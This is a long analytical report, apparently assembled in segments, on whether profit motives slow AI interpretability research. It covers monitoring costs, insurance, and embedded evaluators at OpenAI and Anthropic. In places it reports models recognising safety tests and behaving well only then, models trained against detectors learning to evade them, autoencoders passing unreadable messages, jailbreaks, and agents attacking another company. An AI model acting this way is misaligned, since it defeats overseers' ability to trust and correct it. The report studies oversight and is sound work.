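Some experts are also worried about Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass activity through the same layers more than once so that a model can do more computation before it writes the next token. According to Fortune (2026), their main fear was that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. They were less worried that it had made Astra itself hard to monitor.

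### What remains unsolved

Researchers have no general way to establish the true reason for a model's decision, so they can't directly check whether an explanation is correct. They can plant a hidden objective in a model and test whether a tool finds it, as they did with Claude Haiku 3.5. But a tool that finds planted objectives may still miss ones that arise naturally in training, because those may take a different form inside the model.

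Even a successful test can leave out part of the explanation. Suppose the bank's model rejects anyone who lives in a listed postcode or has less than $1,000 in savings, and an applicant fails on both counts. Changing only her postcode or only her savings leaves her rejected, so an analyst who tested one factor at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Testing every pair would reveal the effect here, but 1,000 features make almost 500,000 pairs, and a decision may depend on more than two features.

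Researchers also don't know how much of a model's activity could be put into words. The part that the Jacobian lens can read accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to describe the trigger, even if other methods could detect it. The choice of layer also affects the explanations. When they trained their autoencoder on a later layer of the model with the planted objective, it identified individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

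Training an explanation system harder can make its output less readable. In early experiments without the preparatory summaries, some autoencoders produced garbled text even as their reconstruction scores rose. The two copies were passing information to each other in a form people couldn't read. The later versions showed little sign of this, but the researchers think it would probably return with enough training.

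A faithful explanation of one decision isn't enough to predict what the model will do in a new situation. Pachocki says the field has no satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training, and he doubts researchers will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

More money could pay for explanations of more tokens, repeated experiments and checks by outsiders. OpenAI, for example, trained each model in its study of size and monitorability only once, so chance may have affected the results. But nobody yet knows how to prove that an explanation is complete, so slow progress on that problem is weak evidence that companies are neglecting it.

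## Has the profit motive slowed interpretability tools or paid for them?

The profit motive has probably done both, in different markets. Where a simple formula would do, at least one company has made money by keeping its formula secret. In frontier AI, companies and their investors have paid for much of the best-known interpretability research. The difficulty of that research seems to slow it more than a lack of money does.

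### A secret formula and three rules

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that companies profit from models nobody can inspect and so have little reason to build understandable ones. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. It uses more than 130 pieces of information about each person. A free algorithm called CORELS produced a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The two models were about equally accurate on records from Broward County in Florida, but a company could not charge courts much for a model as simple as the second.

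The documentation for COMPAS suggests that people could understand its formula without any interpretability research if the company published it, but that would give away a trade secret. COMPAS is therefore a much clearer case of profit blocking an explanation than anything known about the frontier AI companies.

Most of the harm from mistakes also falls on people outside the company. If clerks get each of the 130 answers on a form wrong 1% of the time, about 73% of forms contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). Rudin reports that such errors sometimes determine who gets bail. Physicians, by contrast, have written hundreds of simple scoring systems that are widely used in medicine. They had less to gain from secrecy, which fits her argument, but physicians also need formulas that are quick to use.

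Rudin blames other factors besides profit. Finding the best short list of rules can be a very hard computing problem, and many organisations have no analysts who know how to do it. Her claim that readable models are usually as accurate as opaque ones applies mainly to tables of meaningful facts, such as age and number of arrests. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the competing algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%.

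For language models, however, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports some progress on designs that are readable from the start, but no sign that the techniques will become cheap enough for frontier models (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic, for example, is presumably not withholding a simple, readable version of Claude.

### Explanations that only have to convince

A company that keeps its model closed can sell explanations of its output instead, and the buyer may not be able to tell whether they match how the model works. Rudin's example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that an image model relied on. For one photograph, the maps explaining why it might show a Siberian husky and why it might show a flute looked essentially the same. Anyone who saw only the husky map would think the model had recognised the dog for good reasons.

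Suppose one vendor spends $5 million on a tool that finds the real cause of a loan decision 90% of the time. Another spends $1 million on a tool that finds it 60% of the time but writes equally convincing reports. If banks can't tell the tools apart and pay each vendor $3 million, the first loses $2 million and the second makes $2 million. The first vendor then stops selling its tool, even if banks would have paid extra for it had they known it was more accurate.

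*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a survey which found that organisations often use explanations only internally, for troubleshooting, and don't show them to the people affected. An engineer who trusts a false explanation will repair the wrong thing and then find the fault still there. Companies therefore have a better reason to want faithful tools for their own engineers than for their customers.

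People can also produce misleading explanations without trying to sell anything. The nonprofit news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS's scores and concluded that the program was biased by race. Rudin objects that although the formula used race, COMPAS may not have, since its scores could depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Vendors plausibly have an incentive to sell unfaithful explanations, but nobody seems to have counted how often they act on it.

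### When the law asks for reasons

Legal rules can create demand that customers alone would not. In the United States, a lender that rejects an applicant must give the specific main reasons, at least on request. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk AI systems contribute to decisions that significantly affect them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

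Under these rules, AI companies lose business when their models' decisions can't be explained. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, calls this opacity a legal obstacle to using AI in mortgage assessments, where lenders have to be able to explain their decisions. A frontier company that could give acceptable reasons would gain customers it can't serve now, so the search for revenue would speed up the research. Amodei says Anthropic will try to use interpretability commercially, especially in industries that value explanations highly.

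But a bank can also comply by using a simple model, which requires no new research, or by buying a tool that produces plausible reasons. Rudin makes a similar point about the EU's earlier data protection law, which left unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful. If nobody checks compliance, a rule could enlarge the market for the cheaper tool in the example above.

Even if rules of this kind were well enforced, they would lead companies to fund only part of the work safety researchers want. An applicant needs to know why the bank rejected her, not whether the model would deceive its developers in some other setting. A tool could explain the rejection very well without being any use for detecting that deception.

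### Amodei's race

Amodei's essay, published in April 2025, is also the best-known warning from inside the industry that interpretability might come too late. He compared the goal to a brain scan that would reliably reveal a model's faults, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on reaching it within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he thought AI as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. If both estimates are right, the scan would arrive three to nine years after the systems for which it was most needed.

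Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the company had found at most about 3% of those in Sonnet. Anthropic still aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

Amodei complained that interpretability research got less attention than the constant stream of model releases, but he didn't say that profit had held it back. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it, and argued that if they didn't want Anthropic to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, they should invest more themselves.

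His estimates are better evidence that interpretability lags behind capabilities than that companies spend too little on it. His own company was also helping to bring powerful models closer. In 2025 he described AI progress as unstoppable and proposed to gain time partly through export controls on chips to China, which he thought could give democracies a one- or two-year lead. They could use part of that lead to work on interpretability. By his own dates, this would cover only part of the gap. Seventeen months later, he called for companies to slow down.

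### What companies and investors have paid for

Commercial companies have supported interpretability research from early on. Chris Olah was one of the first people to study systematically what the parts of a neural network do. He began at Google, continued at OpenAI and then helped found Anthropic, which made interpretability central to its plans. The field grew from a handful of people to perhaps hundreds within about five years, according to an 80,000 Hours interview with Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

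Companies have also released tools that help outsiders. In 2024, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published Gemma Scope, a large set of sparse autoencoders (tools that split a model's activity into features) for Google's Gemma 2 models. They explained that the high cost of training a full set had limited such research outside industry. Google paid that cost and let researchers elsewhere, including at rival companies, use the results, which a company concerned only with keeping rivals from benefiting would not have done.

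Anthropic has used interpretability to correct its safety tests. When it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour appeared to fall to zero, but the model had also become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find the pattern of activity that accompanied this recognition, then subtracted it. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. This result made a product about to go on sale look worse, so it is better evidence that Anthropic uses interpretability seriously than a published paper would be.

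Investors have also funded interpretability as a business. The best-funded example is Goodfire, a startup founded in 2024. In April 2025 it raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic, according to Pillsbury (2025), the law firm that advised Goodfire. It raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire* lists an earlier $7 million, which brings the total to about $207 million.

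These sums show how much was raised, not how much was spent on safety. In *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Goodfire promised to spend the first of them on research and on Ember, a platform the company was developing with customers. The investors will want products that sell, and those may not be the tools safety researchers need most.

Goodfire has moved towards using interpretability to shape models during training, which could make them more reliable and is easy to sell. Some safety researchers worry that training models this way would make interpretability less trustworthy as an independent check. A model trained to pass a detector may only learn to evade it, and the same risk arises when training on a model's written reasoning. In that case, the profit motive could pay for a tool while making it less useful for safety.

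### Twenty per cent is a running cost

OpenAI already uses simple tools that read a model's internal activity on a large scale, as the low-compute first stage of its monitoring system. As of August 2026, the company requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and whenever Astra uses tools at all. Before that, it mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest.

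The system adds about 20% to inference compute, which is the compute a model uses to produce its output. Constantin notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its total compute it monitors.

However much companies spend on monitoring, it is a running cost and shouldn't count as research spending. Suppose a company spends 20 units of compute to monitor 100 this year. At the same rate, it will spend 60 to monitor 300 next year, tripling its safety spending without anyone learning anything new about how models work. With research, a company pays for a result once and can keep using it.

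Running costs can still encourage research. If a project costing 10 units halved the overhead, the company would save 30 units next year. OpenAI says it won't charge customers for the monitoring, so it would keep the saving. The profit motive therefore favours research into cheaper detectors, but probably does little for research into more informative but more expensive explanations.

Nanda points out that a monitor as expensive to run as Gemini, Google's main AI model, would double the budget Google needs to run it. He favours linear probes, which multiply each number in an activation by a learned weight and add up the results. A high total might mean that the user is asking for something harmful. For an activation of 4,000 numbers, this takes 4,000 multiplications per token, while running a model with nine billion parameters takes roughly nine billion. Probes are much older than the current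 research into the inner workings of language models, so their success doesn't show that this more ambitious research has been useful.

### Why Google DeepMind changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then stopped treating them as a priority in 2025. The researchers gave detailed scientific reasons for the change, though we would also expect this kind of decision from a company that was underfunding slow research to increase profits.

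Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether the autoencoders helped with the practical task of recognising harmful requests, even when the user had disguised them with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to bypass its restrictions. They trained detectors on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set. Some of the new examples only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an offensive text in capital letters.

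Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new examples. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit its training examples. One that used about 20 features did well on similar examples but clearly worse on the new ones. Adapting the autoencoders to chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse on an autoencoder's reconstruction of an activation than on the original, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded something important.

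The autoencoders did help the team notice that some harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in brackets. Smith and colleagues kept them for finding such differences, though they suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

By the end of 2025 the team had also given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It partly blamed the difficulty of the problem. Autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of going away, and models can compensate when researchers disable one of their parts, which makes experiments harder to interpret. But the team also thought it had made serious tactical mistakes by measuring how accurately autoencoders reconstructed activations instead of whether they were useful. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the hope of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", though he doesn't want the field to shrink.

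A manager who wanted to save money might have made the same decision, since probes are so cheap. The scientific explanation is still more convincing, because the autoencoders could have come out ahead in the test and other groups had already gotten similarly poor results on related tasks. The team also recommends its new approach to academics, who don't answer to shareholders.

The new approach favours quick results. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially values work that could be useful within two to five. It aims to explore an idea for about two weeks before looking for an objective test. The team's reason is that very powerful AI may arrive soon, though the same habits would suit an investor who wants quick returns. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supports the change by citing Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5, where a simple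 method did better than complex ones.

Anthropic has kept developing more elaborate tools, including the expensive autoencoders that describe a model's activity in sentences. Both companies are under pressure to earn money, so this pressure can't fully explain their different choices.

### A programme with no customers

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded explanation research without needing to sell anything. It designed its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021). DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes the aim as enabling soldiers to understand and appropriately trust the machines they would work with. Teams from universities and companies built more explainable models, studied the psychology of explanation and tested the results on data analysis and autonomous systems.

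Some of DARPA's money went to businesses, but the agency chose the goals and didn't need to earn a return. One team, led by the company Charles River Analytics, had a four-year contract worth close to $8 million. Goodfire has raised about 26 times that amount.

DARPA's programme produced public explanation software, collected in a toolkit called XAITK. The main problem, establishing a decision's true cause, remains unsolved, which suggests that removing the need for customers isn't enough to solve it. DARPA also didn't start long before the companies did, since Amodei dates the early research on the insides of image models to between 2014 and 2020.

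The comparison has weaknesses, because most of the programme took place before today's large language models existed, and it focused more on helping people use AI systems than on finding hidden objectives. A public programme with Goodfire's money and access to frontier models might get much further. Even without a profit motive, DARPA shared the mistaken assumption that more accurate models are harder to understand. Rudin blames this assumption for steering researchers away from readable models, and points out that the chart illustrating it in DARPA's announcement had no data behind it.

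### Which brake fits the evidence?

If profit were the main brake on interpretability, we'd expect different things from those we'd expect if difficulty were.

| | If profit is the main brake | If difficulty is the main brake | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model is simple enough to read | The company keeps it secret | The company publishes it | COMPAS remained secret |
| A funder needs no customers | It gets much further | It meets the same obstacles | DARPA's programme left the main problem unsolved |
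| Companies and investors spend more | Tools improve quickly | Progress stays slow and uneven | Researchers have useful tools but no full understanding |
| Monitoring is expensive | Companies avoid it | Companies run it if it works | OpenAI accepted an overhead of about 20% |

The first row supports the view that the profit motive has slowed interpretability tools, but it concerns a company that sells risk scores. The other rows support technical difficulty as the explanation, with varying strength. The DARPA comparison is weak for the reasons above. OpenAI expanded its monitoring only after its agents had attacked another company, so it might not have been willing to pay for it a year earlier. The third row is the best evidence about frontier models, because two well-funded teams and many outside researchers have run into similar technical problems.

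The evidence doesn't rule out a smaller effect of profit. Researchers might have found a better method by now if companies had spent three times as much on interpretability, and no comparison here tests that. In 2025 Amodei asked rival companies to put more resources into it, so he evidently thought more would help.

The difficulty of interpretability and the profit motive can also combine to make the tools late, even if profit doesn't slow the research. Suppose the research takes until 2032 however much anyone spends on it. If powerful models would have arrived in 2035 without commercial pressure but arrive in 2028 with it, the tools come four years after the models instead of three years before them.

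Tools that describe a model's internal activity in sentences may eventually allow a clearer test of whether the profit motive slows interpretability. They cost far more to run than probes, and nobody has shown that they would catch more dangerous behaviour than probes do in everyday use. If someone does show this and companies still run only probes, scientific limitations will be a much less plausible explanation.

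## Could outside money, new rules or different ownership bring the research forward?

Outside money could bring forward research that companies have little reason to pay for, as public funding did for slow cancer trials. But grants don't give researchers access to unreleased models, and much of the new money will come from people who own shares in AI companies. Rules could make companies pay for more of the harm they cause, or let outsiders see what research companies neglect. The effect of ownership is harder to judge, because Anthropic, the most useful test case, listed its shares only in November 2026.

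### Grants that depend on AI shares

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest charitable funders of AI safety. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, one of the two groups OpenAI brought in after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Redwood could therefore study OpenAI's systems without relying on OpenAI for its budget.

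Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. The projection covers all causes and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. If 1% of the money went to AI safety, it would pay for about 11 grants the size of Redwood's every year.

Money from AI shares depends on profit, even if no donor interferes with the research. Suppose a foundation owns $10 billion of AI shares and gives away 5% of their value each year, or $500 million. If one of its grantees discovers a serious danger and the share price halves as a result, the foundation can give only $250 million the next year. Redwood's present grant is less exposed to this risk, since Coefficient's main donors made their fortune at Facebook, but the next wave of funding will be more exposed.

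The link has some merit, because the money grows during a boom, when companies are advancing fastest and safety research is most urgent. A foundation can also sell its AI shares and buy something else. But donors may have to wait. Most of Anthropic's existing shareholders can't sell for up to 180 days after the listing, and its founders and largest holders can't sell for up to a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Exceptions include ordinary employees, who could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day.

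Public money depends less on share prices, but the sums have been small. The UK government's Alignment Project, which funds alignment research around the world, began in 2025 with £15 million, and its backers included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has much more to give and planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. That money was also meant for medicine and other causes, so safety research could get only part of it. The foundation's wealth is also largely in OpenAI shares.

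### What a grant can't buy

Salaries and compute quickly use up a grant. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, Redwood's $36 million grant pays for 36 researchers for one year and leaves nothing for compute. The lowest rough estimate of Anthropic's spending on safety compute in the first half of 2026 is $134 million, nearly four times the grant.

Access is a harder problem because only the companies can provide it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model see too little. A model may do damage while the company is using it internally, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. Models can also recognise tests. Apollo Research does external testing and gains if companies grant this access, but the Hugging Face attack supports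 its case. The attack came from an earlier stage of development, so tests of a finished model couldn't have caught it.

Grants should therefore work best for research that needs little from the companies, such as theory or experiments on public models. Free tools such as Google's Gemma Scope make more of this research possible. Grants would probably help work on frontier models less than they help cancer research, because researchers can find cancer patients in many hospitals but can get an unreleased OpenAI model only from OpenAI.

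### Making companies pay for accidents

Liability addresses the externality by making a company pay for harm to strangers. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can contest these allegations. If the case goes far enough, the state may obtain internal documents showing how the company divided its chips and staff, which would be better evidence about delay than anything outsiders have now.

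Some evidence suggests that legal pressure changes what companies do. xAI restricted Grok's image generation after California opened an investigation, although journalists were also asking questions. But this was a quick product fix, and a company can respond to a lawsuit this way without funding any long-term research.

Liability is weakest for the largest accidents because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company with $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that does $1 trillion of harm, and that a research programme costing $200 million a year would halve that chance.

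| Who saves money | Loss from an accident | Average yearly saving from the research |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $1 trillion | $500 million |
| The company, without insurance | $100 billion | $50 million |
| An insurer that covers $500 billion | $500 billion | $250 million |

The research is worth far more to society than it costs, but the uninsured company would save only $50 million a year by doing it, so it declines. If the law made the company insure itself for $500 billion, and the insurer passed on what the research saved it through a lower premium, the company would save $250 million and do the research.

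Insurance can bring safety research forward only if the insurer can tell that the research reduces the risk. If the insurer charges careful and careless companies the same premium, insurance makes the problem worse, because a company no longer loses its own money when it causes an accident. Economists call this moral hazard, and Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when the insurer's efforts to prevent accidents outweigh it. Insurers can make the company bear part of the loss, inspect its work, or refuse cover unless it follows certain practices.

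Insurers have a mixed record in other industries. Trout cites cases where they enforced safety codes, paid for safety research and even lobbied for stricter regulation. In other cases, they won customers by setting premiums too low, or encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information that might help someone sue.

### One insurer for several companies

Trout proposes compulsory insurance for frontier AI that covers only catastrophic risks. A single specialised insurer would cover the few largest developers, and ideally it would be a mutual, owned by the companies it insures. He would not let a company meet the requirement through a subsidiary that insures only its owner, since this would keep the risk inside the same business.

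A shared insurer could also deal with spillover. In the earlier example, no company would pay for a $10 million study because part of the benefit went to its rivals. If the companies' combined gain of $11 million came from smaller payouts after accidents, an insurer that covered them all could fund the study itself, and would want every company to use the results.

Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear unless a law requires it. The idea also has serious problems. A kind of disaster that has never happened is hard to price, insurance might displace direct regulation, and a mutual might be lenient towards the companies that own it. Even a large compulsory policy could leave most of the harm from a catastrophe uncovered. Trout says his employer, which insures AI products, didn't fund the paper.

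Insurance would probably do most to encourage research that soon reduces the claims insurers pay, such as work on better ways to contain agents. Insurers would gain less from a theory of how models generalise, which might help every company but only after many years, and nothing from preventing harm for which nobody could successfully sue.

### Rules that make neglect easier to see

Requiring companies to publish the share of their compute they use for safety research would help outsiders see when a company moves resources away from it. Anthropic's figure of 6% for one week in July shows that a company can produce such a number. Nobody has shown that publishing it leads companies to do more safety research, and a company could raise its reported share by relabelling projects.

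Independent audits address a different gap, which is that customers and investors can't check a company's safety claims. A state can make audits compulsory, which is the approach Illinois's SB 315 takes. The nuclear industry's example lends some support to outside inspection, but a nuclear regulator can close a plant, and an auditor who can only write a report has much less influence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system could miss the most important risks or protect companies more than people. For example, an auditor who only checks that a company followed its own safety plan gives the company no reason to fund research that the plan leaves out.

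Minimum safety standards can raise investment in known methods, as Tsoy's model implies, but a company can usually meet a standard without inventing anything.

Governments could increase demand for new methods by buying them. In the earlier example, the vendor of the more accurate explanation tool lost money because banks couldn't tell it from a worse one. Suppose a government department tests both tools on models with planted objectives and pays $7 million for any tool that finds them at least 80% of the time. If the better tool succeeds 90% of the time and cost $5 million to develop, its vendor makes $2 million. The other tool succeeds 60% of the time, so its vendor gets nothing from the department. The leukaemia trials suggest that a trusted early measure can attract private research. But nobody has tried this on a large scale for interpretability, and vendors might build tools that find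 planted objectives but miss those that arise naturally.

Antitrust permission would help with the collective action problem between rival companies, mainly by letting them agree to delay new models. They already have some freedom to share research. US law has treated joint research fairly leniently since 1984, when Congress reduced the damages that companies risk on joint projects they report to the authorities. Researchers from several rival companies also wrote the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitoring together, so a lack of permission probably isn't what stops companies from sharing most safety methods. Companies that jointly hold back products, however, can look like a cartel. An agreement to delay models would give safety research more time to catch up, even if it didn't increase the amount of research.

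### OpenAI's four assessors

Companies can also choose to let outsiders in. In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI, with "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced the first four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, including Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR).

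| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI approves which employees it can interview |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | It starts with a single training run |
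| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | It can't publish results about unreleased models |

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, describes the terms of its pilot in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will have six weeks, starting in early December, and can read the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI pays for compute. OpenAI approves each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

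If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other private information. The committee will receive the complete version, which matters because the public won't learn what Transluce finds in the internal model, and that model may be the most advanced one Transluce sees.

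Apollo Research will send six people to OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential evidence, but it can't do so solely because a finding is unfavourable, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI's rules also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

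These terms are better than those of an earlier trial. When METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring in July and August, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. The two groups couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack was rushed. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the researchers spent a total of six days on site and handed much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

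### How independent are they?

Critics say OpenAI has given the assessors much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She adds that only two of them seem to be allowed to talk to employees, who could tell them what they had overlooked. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

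OpenAI replies that it expects to deepen these assessments over time and that the industry has no standards for them yet. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. thezvi thinks both sides have a point, since OpenAI chose credible groups for useful work without being forced to, but fell short of its chief executive's promise. OpenAI was under some outside pressure, because the White House accord it had signed in September includes independent assessment.

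Goodfire is the hardest of the assessors to call independent. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum with over 100 signatories, asks that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and thezvi thinks its work looks much like a contract for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, is one of Goodfire's investors. Even if the arrangement is a poor audit, Goodfire may do more than the other assessors to bring interpretability research forward, because it can try its tools on a frontier company's training runs.

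The assessors also need employees who feel free to talk. Shortly before the announcement, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, apparently for sharing information inappropriately with outside collaborators. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that they followed the working norms of the time and that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute. But if their colleagues are afraid, what they are willing to say will matter more than the official list of approved contacts.

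The largest gap in the assessments, for judging whether profit delays research, is in what OpenAI has asked the assessors to examine. thezvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. None seems designed to find out which projects lose chips before a product launch, either. In 2024, an assessor with records of how chips were allocated could have established whether the compute that Superalignment requested went to ChatGPT's customers or to other research. The longer assessment that Transluce and OpenAI plan for early 2027 comes closer to addressing the question, because it will cover how test results affect release decisions.

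### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic has given one evaluator, METR, much broader access. In October 2026 it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that METR would publish its own assessments of the company's risks. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

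Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question the redactions without revealing the redacted content. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, and compares the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is too favorable to Anthropic, because a bank can't choose its regulator or end the inspection.

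The strongest terms also apply only to METR. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the section on biological and chemical weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, is at that level. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible during the talks, so the evaluators' bargaining may have influenced its final terms.

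GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. OpenAI's pilots of six weeks and four months don't meet that standard. Continuous assessment would be particularly useful for detecting delay, because an assessor who stays for a year can see what happens to a slow project before, during and after a product launch.

### Who can overrule the shareholders?

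OpenAI, like Anthropic, is a public benefit corporation. This status protects directors who accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but it doesn't oblige them to spend any particular amount on safety. In Delaware, where many American companies register, the members of the public who are supposed to benefit can't sue to enforce the directors' duty to consider the public benefit; only shareholders with a large enough stake can.

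Anthropic has added its own protections, which prevent people who buy its ordinary shares from outvoting its founders or its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and they keep that percentage however many new shares the company sells. They own only about 10% of the company, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic, holds another special share that elects four of the seven directors.

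An investor who wanted Anthropic to close a slow interpretability project therefore couldn't force the closure by replacing the directors. Defenders can also point out that the founders left OpenAI because they worried it wasn't developing AI safely, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) recounts. If the founders still care more about safety than other investors do, their control should make slow research more likely to survive a bad year.

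But the same control protects the founders from anyone who wants them to be more careful. thezvi reports that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and that it will become powerful only once enough founders leave. He thinks the trust looks suited to good corporate governance but not to overseeing AI safety. Anthropic also weakened its pause pledge while the founders were in charge, so founder control doesn't guarantee the company will keep an expensive promise.

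The voting rules protect Anthropic from shareholders' orders, but it still has some reasons to please them. The founders' stake was worth about $150 billion when the shares went on sale, so a 10% fall would cost them $15 billion. Many employees also own shares, and a company whose shares are falling may struggle to recruit researchers.

### What the listing changes

Anthropic's shares were sold at $83 each and closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, 19 November 2026. The founders sold about 23 million of the shares for roughly $1.9 billion. The company itself raised about $79 billion from the public offering and another $26 billion from a private sale to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Those six companies make or sell the chips and computing services that AI developers use, so they may profit from Anthropic's growth both as shareholders and as suppliers.

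The new money gives Anthropic more room to fund slow research, at least for now. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and only $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due within 12 months. But its total spending commitments are about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Its cash and the new money come to about $237 billion, so roughly $658 billion has to come from later revenue or further fundraising. The Tech Portal also reports that Anthropic moved from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Cutting safety research wouldn't close a gap of that size, but managers looking for savings might still cut it.

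OpenAI may list its shares as early as 2027. That would allow a comparison like the one Hausman made between nuclear reactors that changed owners and those that didn't. If safety research slowed at Anthropic after its listing, but slowed at OpenAI only after OpenAI's own listing, shareholders' expectations would be a likely cause. With only two companies, though, an accident or a change of leadership at either could produce the same pattern.

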